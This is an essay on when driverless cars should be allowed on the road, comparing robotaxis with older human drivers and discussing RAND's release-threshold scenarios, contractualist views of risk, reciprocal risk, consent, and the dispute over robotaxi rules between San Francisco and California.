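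In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios and found that the 10% rule saved more lives than waiting in most of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, although a passage it quotes from the report gives hundreds of thousands even for the short term. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths as the 10% rule, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

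RAND worked through two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when 90% safer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from:

lives saved in a year = deaths expected without the cars × the cars' share of miles × the reduction in the death rate

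With 40,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 2% of all miles would save 80 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 28,800. If deaths stay at 40,000 a year and both safety and use grow in a straight line between RAND's dates, early release saves 840,000 lives by 2070 and late release saves 432,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the ratio of early to late is almost the same as RAND's.

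Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years. Nearly all the benefit comes from starting mass adoption 20 years sooner, rather than from faster learning. If the early cars took until 2040 to become 90% safer, as the late ones do, early release would still save about 821,000 lives.

The result therefore depends on how long a strict rule would delay the cars. If engineers could make them 90% safer by 2025 without selling any, and the cars then spread at the late scenario's faster rate, waiting would save 864,000 lives, slightly more than early release. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars would improve so quickly without widespread use, because they learn from driving.

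Waymo's record suggests that a fleet can improve a great deal while it is still tiny, at least on city streets and for injuries. Its cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 0.006% of US driving, and the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In RAND's early scenario, which assumed that uptake would grow in a straight line, automated cars would be driving about 12% of all miles by now. They have fallen far short of that even though no US federal rule required them to be 75% or 90% safer first, so something other than a strict safety threshold must have held them back. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* predicts significant safety gains only when the cars are common and affordable, probably in the 2040s to 2060s.

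The 10% rule also requires knowing that a car is 10% safer. Koopman and Wagner point out that the RAND study treated safety at release as perfectly known, when in practice it is a forecast with wide error bars. Judging by deaths alone, a fleet exactly 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. Human drivers would cause about 240 deaths over that distance, at the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A company that aimed for a 10% margin could easily release a car more dangerous than the average driver without knowing it.

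### Backlash, extra travel and safer human driving

Groves worried that the first deaths might turn an unprepared public against the technology and put it "on ice for 20 years", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. In the simplified calculation, early release saves only about 303,000 lives by 2070, fewer than waiting does, if a backlash takes all the cars off the road in 2025 and sales resume in 2045 with cars that are 90% safer and spread at the faster rate. But if waiting carries no risk of a backlash, early release still saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a freeze is above about 76%.

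No backlash so far has been that broad. The Uber and Cruise crashes helped to end those companies' programmes, while Waymo kept expanding. Kalra nevertheless thought that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash against even a fairly safe car could stop the whole industry. (Her husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on it.)

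Extra travel is a bigger problem for the 10% rule. Fehr & Peers' *How Will Autonomous Vehicles Influence the Future of Travel?* averaged the results of several travel models and found that automated cars would increase vehicle miles by 31% if no rule required people to share rides. If everyone switched to cars that were 10% safer and drove 31% more, deaths would rise by 18%, since 0.9 × 1.31 is 1.18. The cars would have to be about 24% safer to keep deaths level. If they were 90% safer, deaths would still fall by 87%. Kalra and Groves's model does include extra travel as an input.

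Human driving can also become safer in the meantime. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the US death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million miles, and NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 was 1.10. A car that was 10% safer than human driving in 2024 would have been less than 3% safer than human driving in 2025 if it had not improved. Lower speed limits and automatic braking would shrink the advantage further. The benefit of releasing a driverless car depends on how many people would die under the best policies a government would otherwise adopt, which may be far fewer than die today.

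The RAND study makes a good case against waiting for near-perfect driverless cars if the wait would be long. It gives much weaker support to a threshold of exactly 10%, because extra travel, measurement error or a single good year for human drivers could cancel out a safety gain that small.

### The argument from consistency

Kalra also compared automated cars with new human drivers, who only have to meet a fairly low standard before they are allowed on the road. An older driver makes a harder test, because an 85-year-old is unlikely to improve with practice. The argument can be set out like this:

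1. Society lets an 85-year-old drive at a known risk.
2. This machine poses less risk.
3. If society permits one kind of driving, it may not forbid a less risky kind on grounds of risk.
4. So society may not forbid this machine on grounds of risk.

The first premise is true, but the permission covers little driving per person. Tefft's rates imply that drivers aged 85 and over averaged only about 3,500 miles a year. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would drive about 200 million miles a year, as much as 57,000 such drivers. Risk per mile is still the fairer comparison, because many of those miles replace somebody else's driving, but a single decision about a fleet exposes the public to far more driving than a single licence does.

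Society may also tolerate the risk that some older drivers pose without thinking it acceptable, because licensing offices cannot stop the dangerous ones from driving without also stopping many safe ones. Regulators of driverless cars do not face that problem, because they can restrict one company's software without stopping anyone else from driving.

Whether the second premise is true depends on which risk is meant. A machine could have a lower fatal crash rate than drivers aged 85 and over and still be a poor driver, because their fragility raises that rate. A fairer test is the risk to people outside the vehicle. On Tefft's figures, drivers aged 85 and over would have been involved in about three such deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, and drivers in their 50s would have been involved in one or two. Waymo was in at most about three fatal crashes over that distance, so its record is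 not yet enough to tell which group it resembles. The evidence for the premise is much stronger for Waymo's injury crashes, and there is almost none for other companies' cars.

That leaves the third premise, which is the most doubtful. It is false if the older driver and the machine differ in a relevant way, and people have suggested several such differences.

### Differences between an older driver and a machine

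The most obvious difference is that older drivers mostly endanger themselves. People may take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on others, and a driverless car has no driver to endanger, so the older driver's total risk should not be used as the limit. But society also permits the extra risk that the oldest and youngest drivers pose to people outside their vehicles, so there is still a case for treating a machine equally if it is less dangerous to those people than these drivers are.

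A second objection concerns what is lost by a refusal. Taking away a licence can isolate a person and may damage their health, while a company refused a permit loses only money. Its passengers may lose more. AARP's *Vehicle Automation and Fully Self-Driving Cars* lists greater mobility for older and disabled people among the potential benefits. When California was deciding whether to allow driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours, groups representing blind people, people with epilepsy and people with cerebral palsy wrote to the regulator about the matter, according to Aged Care Guide's *Are self-driving cars safe for seniors?*

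The strength of the passengers' claim depends on what other transport they can use. A blind man in San Francisco can call an ordinary taxi, so he would lose some privacy or convenience if driverless ones were banned. An 85-year-old in a village without buses would lose much more, but no driverless taxi serves her yet. For now, a permit would not help most of the people with the strongest claim.

Many older drivers also limit their own driving, for example by staying home after dark. A driverless car's operating domain limits it in a similar way, and its software can enforce the limit more reliably than a person in a hurry. But the limit works only if the car detects that it is about to cross it. Koopman and Wagner list this among the unsolved problems, because the software may not detect that an unexpected situation is at the edge of its domain. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into closed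 freeway construction zones. A person with dementia may also fail to recognise when they are about to cross a limit, and may not realise that their driving has become worse, so the difference between people and driverless cars in this respect is one of degree.

The safety of driverless cars should be considered before the question of who answers for their crashes. Some people think that a human driver deserves more tolerance because a human can be held to account. An older driver who kills a cyclist can lose her licence or go to prison, and she has to live with what she did. A company can pay damages and lose its permit, but it may be that nobody in the company did anything that deserves punishment. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin assume that the cars crash less often and less severely than average drivers, and then ask who should answer for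 a crash. If that is unclear, a government has good reason to settle liability before release, but prosecuting a driver does not undo the cyclist's death, and a less dangerous machine would have been less likely to hit him.

*Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people generally judge a human driver's actions in a crash dilemma more permissible than the same actions by a machine. One suggested reason is that they can imagine being the driver and having a split second to decide. This sympathy is a good reason to punish a driver less after a crash, but not a reason to prefer the more dangerous driver beforehand.

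The most serious difference is that one software fault can recur across a fleet. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would kill 50 people a year over a fleet's mileage. The fleet kills 10 in a normal year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update will kill 2,000 before the company withdraws it. The expected number of deaths is:

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 29.9

The fleet is safer on average, but it could cause a disaster that 57,000 older drivers acting separately could not. A regulator who refused to accept that chance would be objecting to a risk, so the third premise fails if "risk" means only the average.

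A regulator can reduce the danger without a ban by limiting the size of the fleet. With a tenth as many cars, the same fault would kill about 200 people. US law already limits the number of vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards. A paper from RAND describes a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year for each exemption and industry requests to raise it to as many as 100,000, which would increase exposure fortyfold. The cap does not apply to driverless cars that meet the standards. Releasing updates to a few cars at a time would also help, and would burden passengers less than a cap.

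Finally, a regulator can require a machine's maker to improve it. A company can correct a fault in thousands of cars at once, while an 85-year-old's eyesight can improve only as far as medicine allows. Skeptic treats this as a central advantage of the technology, but also reports that officials in Austin found more school-bus violations after Waymo had updated its software. Because the machine can be improved, it is reasonable to demand things of it that licensing offices don't ask of older drivers, such as the learning from near misses that Koopman and Wagner call for.

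The consistency argument refutes the common position that a machine must stay off the road because it will sometimes kill somebody. It does not show that a machine should be released as soon as it is safer than an 85-year-old. A government may set conditions for a fleet that it would not set for a person, such as a cap, staged updates and continuous reporting, because a fleet carries a risk of disaster that a person does not, and because its maker can do more about its faults than a person can about theirs.

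### Whether people should still be allowed to drive

If society consistently refuses unnecessary risks, a sufficiently safe driverless car might also make human driving unacceptable. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* observes that driving is a standard example of a risk people may impose on others, and that most philosophers would reject a theory of risk that forbade it. However, the paper argues that ordinary driving would become wrong if safer, affordable driverless cars were available.

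Monash University philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) reached the same conclusion in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They argue that selling driverless cars is unethical while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. They also argue that human driving should be illegal once the cars are safer for third parties, because a person at the wheel would then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. Laws against drunk driving show that the public resents risks that are not needed to get people where they are going.

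They expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. Someone injured by a driver who had switched off a safer automated system could sue the driver for negligence in taking the wheel. Victims could also sue manufacturers for offering manual control, arguing that it made the car needlessly dangerous. Cheaper insurance for cars that people cannot drive would add to the pressure.

Sparrow and Howard notice a problem with their own threshold. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a machine can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. For example, if 100 drivers all cover the same distance, and 90 of them cause two crashes per million miles while the other ten cause 22, the average is four. A machine that causes three would cause 25% fewer crashes than the average but 50% more than nine out of ten drivers.

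Replacing everybody with the machine would prevent crashes overall, but it would cause more crashes than the careful drivers it replaced. Someone who objects to trading one person's safety for another's might insist that the machine be safer than most drivers, or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard reply that governments have to reason about overall results, and that engineers will soon close the gap between the average driver and the best. Another reply is that careful drivers share the road with reckless ones, so they too would gain if the reckless ones stopped driving. They would lose only if they switched to the machine and the reckless drivers did not.

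Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also favour banning human-driven cars from regular traffic once driverless ones are significantly safer. They use a thought experiment about hand grenades to argue that the risk of ordinary traffic is too large to ignore and that people do not accept such risks without some compensation. At present, everyone who bears the risk can also benefit from driving. Once a driverless car can provide the same transport, anyone who insists on driving exposes others to extra risk mainly for their own enjoyment. Müller and Gogoll also propose a way to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving.

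A defender of human driving can answer that society already allows people to drive purely for pleasure. Someone who goes for a Sunday drive could have stayed at home, so the trip adds the whole risk of driving. Someone who drives to work instead of riding in a driverless car adds only the difference between the human's risk and the machine's. Anyone who permits the Sunday drive should therefore permit the commute. This is a good reply to the claim that each human driver wrongs other people. It is a weaker objection to a law against human driving, because millions of small risks can add up to thousands of deaths, and governments set speed limits for that reason.

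The treatment of older drivers is a better defence. If Waymo's figures are right, the average human driver has about 5.6 times the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars. Drivers aged 85 and over have 4.2 times the fatal crash rate of middle-aged drivers, and governments still let them drive. The two ratios measure different kinds of crash, and much of the second arises because older people are more likely to die when they crash. Still, the comparison shows that society does not ban a group of drivers merely because another group is several times safer, but also considers what the more dangerous group would lose.

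That loss would shrink if a good substitute existed. *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* (Turner, 2025) argues that a harmful practice becomes wrong once a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and does the same job. For example, surgery without anaesthetic became wrong only after ether and chloroform were available. Turner thinks a driverless car must be at least as safe as the average human driver in all conditions to count as doing the same job. No current car meets that standard, since Waymo has stopped using freeways and has little record in snow. Turner also distinguishes what is morally wrong from what should be illegal, although he would support legal mandates in some cases where people don't switch voluntarily.

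Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tried to derive a right to drive from basic rights such as freedom of movement, and failed. He found a better justification in the consequences of allowing people to drive, but only away from public roads. People could then still drive as a hobby, much as they ride horses.

If driving restrictions were meant to protect other people, they would apply to teenagers and drivers in their early 20s before older drivers. Restricting older drivers first would make sense if the aim were to prevent drivers' own deaths, but forcing competent adults to give up driving for their own safety is much harder to justify.

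Governments might still restrict older drivers first, because many already have separate licence rules for them and people propose new ones. *Establishing Regulatory Guardrails for Elderly Drivers* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) describes proposals by Hoffman and Robertson to change US state licence laws to protect the public from drivers in cognitive decline while preserving older people's autonomy for as long as possible. Cheap driverless taxis would make it easier to refuse a doubtful renewal, since the person could still get to the doctor. That would be an improvement for someone who is no longer fit to drive, but it would be unfair to use the taxis as an excuse to stop safe 80-year-olds from driving while more dangerous 20-year-olds stay on the road.

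The effect on older drivers would also depend on how governments restrict human driving. Sparrow and Howard think governments could not ban it all at once, because cars last so long (the average American car was 11.4 years old in 2014). They expect laws that require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual option. Under such a law, older people who keep the cars they already own might be among the last to stop driving.

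None of this is close to happening. Some American politicians want to require a human in the vehicle instead. Skeptic describes a New York bill that would require a driver behind the wheel of every vehicle for hire, partly to protect drivers' jobs.

### Beyond driving

Comparing AI with human performance works unusually well for driving because millions of people do the same job as the machine, police and insurers record many of the failures, and most crashes hurt only a few people. Other uses of AI only partly meet these conditions.

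In a hypothetical example, radiologists and a computer program read mammograms from the same 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The radiologists find 48 of the cancers and call back 400 healthy women for further tests, while the program finds 51 and calls back 700. The program misses three fewer cancers but causes 300 more false alarms, so which is better depends on how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed cancer. Even the number of missed cancers may take years to establish, because some appear only later.

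As with driving, there is more than one human standard to choose from. A hospital could compare the program with its average radiologist, its best one, or the two radiologists who now check each scan together. In a clinic with no radiologist, a program worse than the average radiologist might still save lives.

A human baseline for a general AI system is often a test score, which is a weaker guide to safety than a crash rate. The score depends on whether the people tested were experts, how much time they had and which tools they could use. It also measures the share of questions answered correctly rather than the harm caused per use. A system can beat most lawyers in an exam and still do more damage in practice if its rare mistakes are worse than theirs or if clients trust it without checking.

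Machines can also fail in ways that people do not. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, describes a Cruise car that drove into the back of an articulated bus in 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the laser sensor's correct reading. Another time, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and trapped a driver among them. Cummings argues that automation moves human error from driving to writing software, where it is harder to find. A crash rate will include the collision with the bus, but nobody could have learned from human crash records to test for that failure.

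Comparison with human performance gives very little guidance where a single failure could be catastrophic. If a system runs n times without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion uses without one, and nobody could responsibly run that test if the disaster might kill millions of people. There may also be no human rate to compare it with, because no individual does the same job in a million places at once.

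The argument for early release also does not hold if the first serious failure could be irreversible. In the RAND scenarios, engineers learn from crashes, and decades of safer driving outweigh the early deaths. That works because each crash is small enough for society to absorb and correct. After an irreversible failure, there might be no later decades in which to make up the loss. A regulator would therefore need evidence, before the system's first use, about the worst it could do and whether people could stop it in time.

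## Who bears the risk and who has agreed to it

Switching to driverless cars could reduce total road deaths and still put some people in more danger. Consider a hypothetical region that has 1,000 road deaths a year with human drivers and 800 after driverless cars replace them.

| People killed in a year | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In vehicles | 700 | 450 | 250 fewer |
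| Outside vehicles | 300 | 350 | 50 more |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 fewer |

Waymo reports fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists too, so its record does not fit this pattern. Another company's cars could fit it if they protected their passengers well but detected pedestrians poorly. Koopman and Widen imagine a starker case, in which total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. They expect that some of the people affected would object even though total harm had fallen.

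Someone who simply adds up harms would welcome the change in the table, because 200 fewer people die. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this method ignores who benefits and who is harmed. One of his examples is a polluting factory whose economic benefits to the whole country exceed its total harm to health. The neighbours bear all the health risk but get only a small share of the money.

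In another example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 people, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so adding up harms favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. That may be right, but releasing the gas would probably kill about nine more people, so protecting individuals from an unfair share of risk can lead to many more deaths overall.

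To give priority to the worst off, we need to know who they are, and the death counts alone do not show this. Suppose the region has 11 million people. If each person rides and walks as much as everyone else, each person's yearly chance of dying on the road falls from 91 in a million to 73 in a million, and everyone gains. Suppose instead that 10 million people always travel in vehicles and one million always walk or cycle.

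| Yearly road deaths per million people | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those who always ride | 70 | 45 |
| Those who always walk or cycle | 300 | 350 |

Pedestrians and cyclists were already in more danger, and the change increases that danger, so a rule that gives strict priority to the worst off forbids it. A milder rule gives their deaths extra weight. The change saves five people in vehicles for each additional pedestrian or cyclist killed, so the milder rule still allows it unless a pedestrian's or cyclist's death counts more than five times as much as a death in a vehicle.

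A rule that no group may end up worse off also forbids the change in the divided population. Where everyone rides and walks equally, the result depends on whether people outside vehicles count as a group. More of them die, but each person gains more safety when riding than they lose when walking. Real populations fall between these two cases. Most adults both ride and walk, while some people, such as those too poor to run a car, travel mostly on foot.

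### Chances beforehand and deaths afterwards

Even if driverless cars lower everybody's risk, they will kill some people who would have lived under human driving. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a case in which the cars halve 32,000 yearly deaths by saving 20,000 people and causing 4,000 new deaths, and he found this trading of lives troubling.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply to him in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They agree that a liberal state may not sacrifice some people for the benefit of others, but deny that introducing driverless cars would do so. In their view, whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the chances at the time, not on what happens later. If a friend advises a traveller to fly from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat, the advice is good even if the plane crashes. A modern glued-in windscreen may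 occasionally delay a rescue and lead to someone's death, but having one was still in that person's interest. However, they think it could be a major ethical problem if the cars raised the risk for an identifiable group. The million people who always walk or cycle are such a group.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism makes this condition more precise. Under this theory, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. In an example from Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), contractualists would save Ann's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

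Philosophers disagree about what determines the strength of a person's objection to a risk. On the *ex ante* view, it depends on their chances before the outcome is known. On the *ex post* view, it depends on the harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer, even if nobody yet knows who.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child on average, against 8 for the first. A doctor who cared only about one child would choose the second vaccine, and the same reasoning applies to every other child.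 On the ex post view, the doctor should choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Scanlon took the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

Rüger rejects Frick's conclusion, using a case of his own. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weak. He will either shoot the person in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose stronger glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure them, leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, any hostage might be in the weak one. Each can expect a life worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under the ex ante view Zeta is left to die. Rüger sees no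 reason why opaque glass should make that right.

A similar problem could arise with driverless cars. Koopman and Widen point out that if a company's training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, its software might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Until somebody tests for this, every pedestrian's chance of being hit seems equally small, so the car is acceptable on the ex ante view. A test would reveal that people in yellow are in much greater danger. The company could therefore make its car look acceptable by not running the test.

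Frick's partial answer is to excuse ignorance only when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably be expected to spend. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes another, which is to judge complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk given what people know. People in yellow would then presumably have a strong complaint before anyone ran the test.

The usual objection to the ex post view is that it forbids nearly everything, since flying, building and driving are all certain to kill somebody eventually. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, replies that the view is less strict when lives are at stake on both sides. Suppose that ambulances will run over and kill one person if they may ignore traffic rules, and that two patients will die if ambulances must obey them. The strongest complaint on each side is a death, so the number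 of deaths can break the tie, though not all contractualists accept this tie-break.

Suppose a driverless car kills a woman who would have lived under human driving. On the ex post view, she has the strongest possible complaint against the switch to driverless cars. Each person whom human drivers would have killed has an equally strong complaint against keeping human drivers, and there are more of these people. If it is right to settle a tie between equal complaints by numbers, the switch is permissible.

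On the ex ante view, the answer depends on how she travelled. If she rode and walked as much as everyone else, her chance of dying fell from 91 to 73 in a million, so the decision was in her interest even though it led to her death. If she always walked, her chance rose by 50 in a million, while the chance for each person who rides fell by only 25. She then has the strongest complaint, and the change wronged her. Surprisingly, the change is acceptable in both populations if we judge it by actual deaths, but only in the first if we judge it by each person's chances.

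In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live with. People's chances of harm, judged beforehand, seem the better guide for choosing a transport policy, because every available policy will kill someone. But a regulator who relies on these chances has to assess them separately for each group and make companies search for groups like the workers in yellow.

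### Reciprocal risk

Drivers endanger each other, but a pedestrian who never drives bears this risk without imposing it on anyone. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, thought this difference explained much of the law on compensation for accidents. Two aircraft flying near each other create a reciprocal risk because each endangers the other about equally, whereas an aircraft flying over a house creates a non-reciprocal risk because the people inside do not endanger the aircraft.

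Fletcher argued that people are entitled to compensation for harm from non-reciprocal risks but not from reciprocal ones. He wrote of ordinary traffic, "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving." A careless driver exceeds the level of risk that drivers share and so owes compensation.

The theory also explains an English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, although building it was legal and his contractors, not he, had been negligent. Fletcher argues that the reservoir created an unusual danger in mining country, and the mine posed no similar danger in return. He thought the neighbour would have lost the case in a district full of mills and reservoirs.

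The underlying principle is that everyone has a right to about the same security from risk. This right entitles people to compensation if a useful activity injures them, but not to stop the activity. Fletcher contrasted this with an approach in which victims bear their own losses if the activity's benefits exceed its harms. The families of the 50 additional people killed outside vehicles would then get nothing, because total deaths had fallen.

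Older drivers do fairly well by Fletcher's test of reciprocal risk. They drive so little that they pose less risk per year to people outside their cars than middle-aged drivers do, and they are more likely to die if somebody else hits them because they are more fragile. An 85-year-old may therefore face more risk from other drivers than she imposes on them. Like any driver, she poses a risk to a child on the pavement that the child does not pose to her.

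A robotaxi company is in a different position, because a pedestrian can dent its car but cannot injure the company, which suggests that the risk is non-reciprocal. But Fletcher also required the risk to be greater than the one the victim creates. If Waymo's figures are right, a pedestrian who drives to work endangers other people more per mile than a Waymo does, so her claim to special protection from the Waymo is fairly weak. A child or a blind man who never drives has a strong claim. Courts would struggle to sort victims by how much they drive, so it would be simpler to compensate everyone the cars injure who was not at fault.

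Fletcher excused people who acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger. One of his examples is a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab near pedestrians to escape a gunman. A robotaxi company would rarely have such an excuse, since it chooses to run the fleet and knows its cars will sometimes hit people.

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that reciprocity has no compelling moral basis. He thinks who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it matter more. For a robotaxi company, these criteria give much the same result as reciprocity, because the company can change its software and collects the fares, while a pedestrian can do little to avoid the risk except stay at home. They are more lenient than reciprocity for an older driver in the countryside, who can avoid some risk by not driving at night but may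 lose most of her independence if she stops driving altogether.

Hansson holds that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) applies such ideas by sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles.

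| | Exposed to the risk | Benefits | Decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older driver | Yes, more than most | Yes | Yes, within licence rules |
| Robotaxi passenger | Yes | Yes | Only whether to ride |
| Pedestrian who never uses robotaxis | Yes | Only if the streets become safer | Only as a voter |
| Robotaxi company | Financially | Yes | Yes, within its permits |

The company exposes the pedestrian to a risk she had no part in deciding on, and bears no physical risk itself. An older driver has all three roles, which gives her a personal reason to be careful. Letting older people drive may also meet Hansson's condition for most of the people they endanger, because those people can expect to grow old and will probably want to keep driving. A robotaxi meets the condition for a pedestrian if it replaces more dangerous drivers on her street or if she can use the service, but not if it only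 adds traffic and gives her nothing in return.

### Who has agreed

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander treat informed consent and the acceptance of risk as of primary importance. Consent is easiest to establish for passengers, because someone who books a robotaxi knows that nobody is driving and can usually call an ordinary taxi instead.

Whether that consent is informed depends on what the company publishes. A passenger needs to know how often its cars crash on the kind of road she will use, and an 85-year-old also needs to know that a crash is much more likely to kill her than a younger passenger. Waymo publishes enough to give a rough idea of its crash rate on city streets, but most of its rivals don't. A passenger also consents only for herself and perhaps her children, not for the cyclist in the next lane.

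Nobody asks cyclists or pedestrians whether they accept the risk, and requiring their consent would not work. Hansson points out that if every exposed person had to agree, any resident could stop everybody else from driving in town. The drivers could in turn stop that resident from heating a house with coal, because the smoke endangers them. He concludes that such a rule would produce "a society of stalemates".

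Philosophers have therefore asked what risks people would agree to under fair conditions, for example if they did not know whether they would be riding or walking. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the region's 11 million people would prefer 800 deaths to 1,000. But Hansson objects that people would not all follow the same rule for dealing with risk.

People could reasonably disagree about the earlier example of a fleet that is safer on average but could kill 2,000 people through one faulty update. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would accept the fleet, while someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters would refuse it, so it is not obvious what "people" would have agreed to. Hypothetical consent works well when a machine reduces an ordinary risk for everyone, but poorly when it introduces a new kind of risk.

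That leaves consent through elected government. Voters choose representatives, who pass traffic laws that also bind people who voted against them. This is the most practical form of consent, and it covers older drivers. But it means little if the government leaves the important decision to somebody else. Salem and colleagues say that society has to negotiate how much risk is acceptable, yet the EU regulation they discuss makes the manufacturer define the criteria. A company can know far more than a parliament about its software, but that knowledge gives it no special authority to decide how many pedestrian deaths are acceptable.

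### San Francisco and the state of California

Consent through government also depends on which government decides. In California, two state agencies issue robotaxi permits: the Department of Motor Vehicles for the vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission for the passenger service. San Francisco supplies the streets, traffic police and fire crews, but it cannot refuse a permit.

San Francisco's complaints have mostly been about blocked streets and emergency crews rather than crash rates. Its fire department had already reported dozens of cases of interference before stalled Waymos added to gridlock on July 4, 2026. That month, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide rules on how autonomous vehicles operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday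 traffic* (2026).

The city also took its complaints to the federal government, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026) in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. The article mentions malfunctions during a power outage and the holiday traffic jams. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards that are meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

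On 14 August, four weeks after news of the mayor's request, the Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that the expansion covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The Department of Motor Vehicles had approved the same areas the year before. The department's November order barring Waymo from freeways shows that the state is willing to restrict the company, but the order does not bar it from the city's streets.

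Santa Monica has tried a different route, suing over the noise and disturbance from Waymo's charging sites under nuisance law, which cities can use against many kinds of business. The city won a preliminary order limiting operations there, but *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) reports that a California court overturned it in September. Waymo can again operate the sites overnight while the case goes to trial. This dispute is between a city and a company rather than a city and the state, but it also concerns a service that burdens a few neighbours and is used across a much wider area.

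The case for state control is that separate rules in every city would make a regional service almost impossible, and that one city's residents could block a car that makes travel safer for everyone else. Cities also have no power to ban 85-year-old drivers from their streets. But San Francisco has only about 2% of California's population, so its voters have little influence over a state decision that mainly affects their streets, and residents of a single district such as the Tenderloin have even less.

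A reasonable division of authority would leave crash safety to the state, which can compare companies and employ specialists, and give cities limited powers over matters they know better. For example, a fire chief could immediately close streets to robotaxis during a large fire. That would address San Francisco's main complaint without giving the city a general veto. A city could abuse even limited powers by closing streets whenever taxi drivers complained, so the state would need to hear appeals.

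### Nobody agreed to human drivers either

A defender of driverless cars can reply that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. No one asks parents before licensing their neighbour, or cyclists before renewing an 85-year-old's licence. If a lack of individual consent ruled out robotaxis, it would rule out all driving.

This defeats the demand for individual consent. It also has some force as a comparison of risks. The pedestrian never consented to the human driver, and she has less to object to if a safer robotaxi takes that driver's place.

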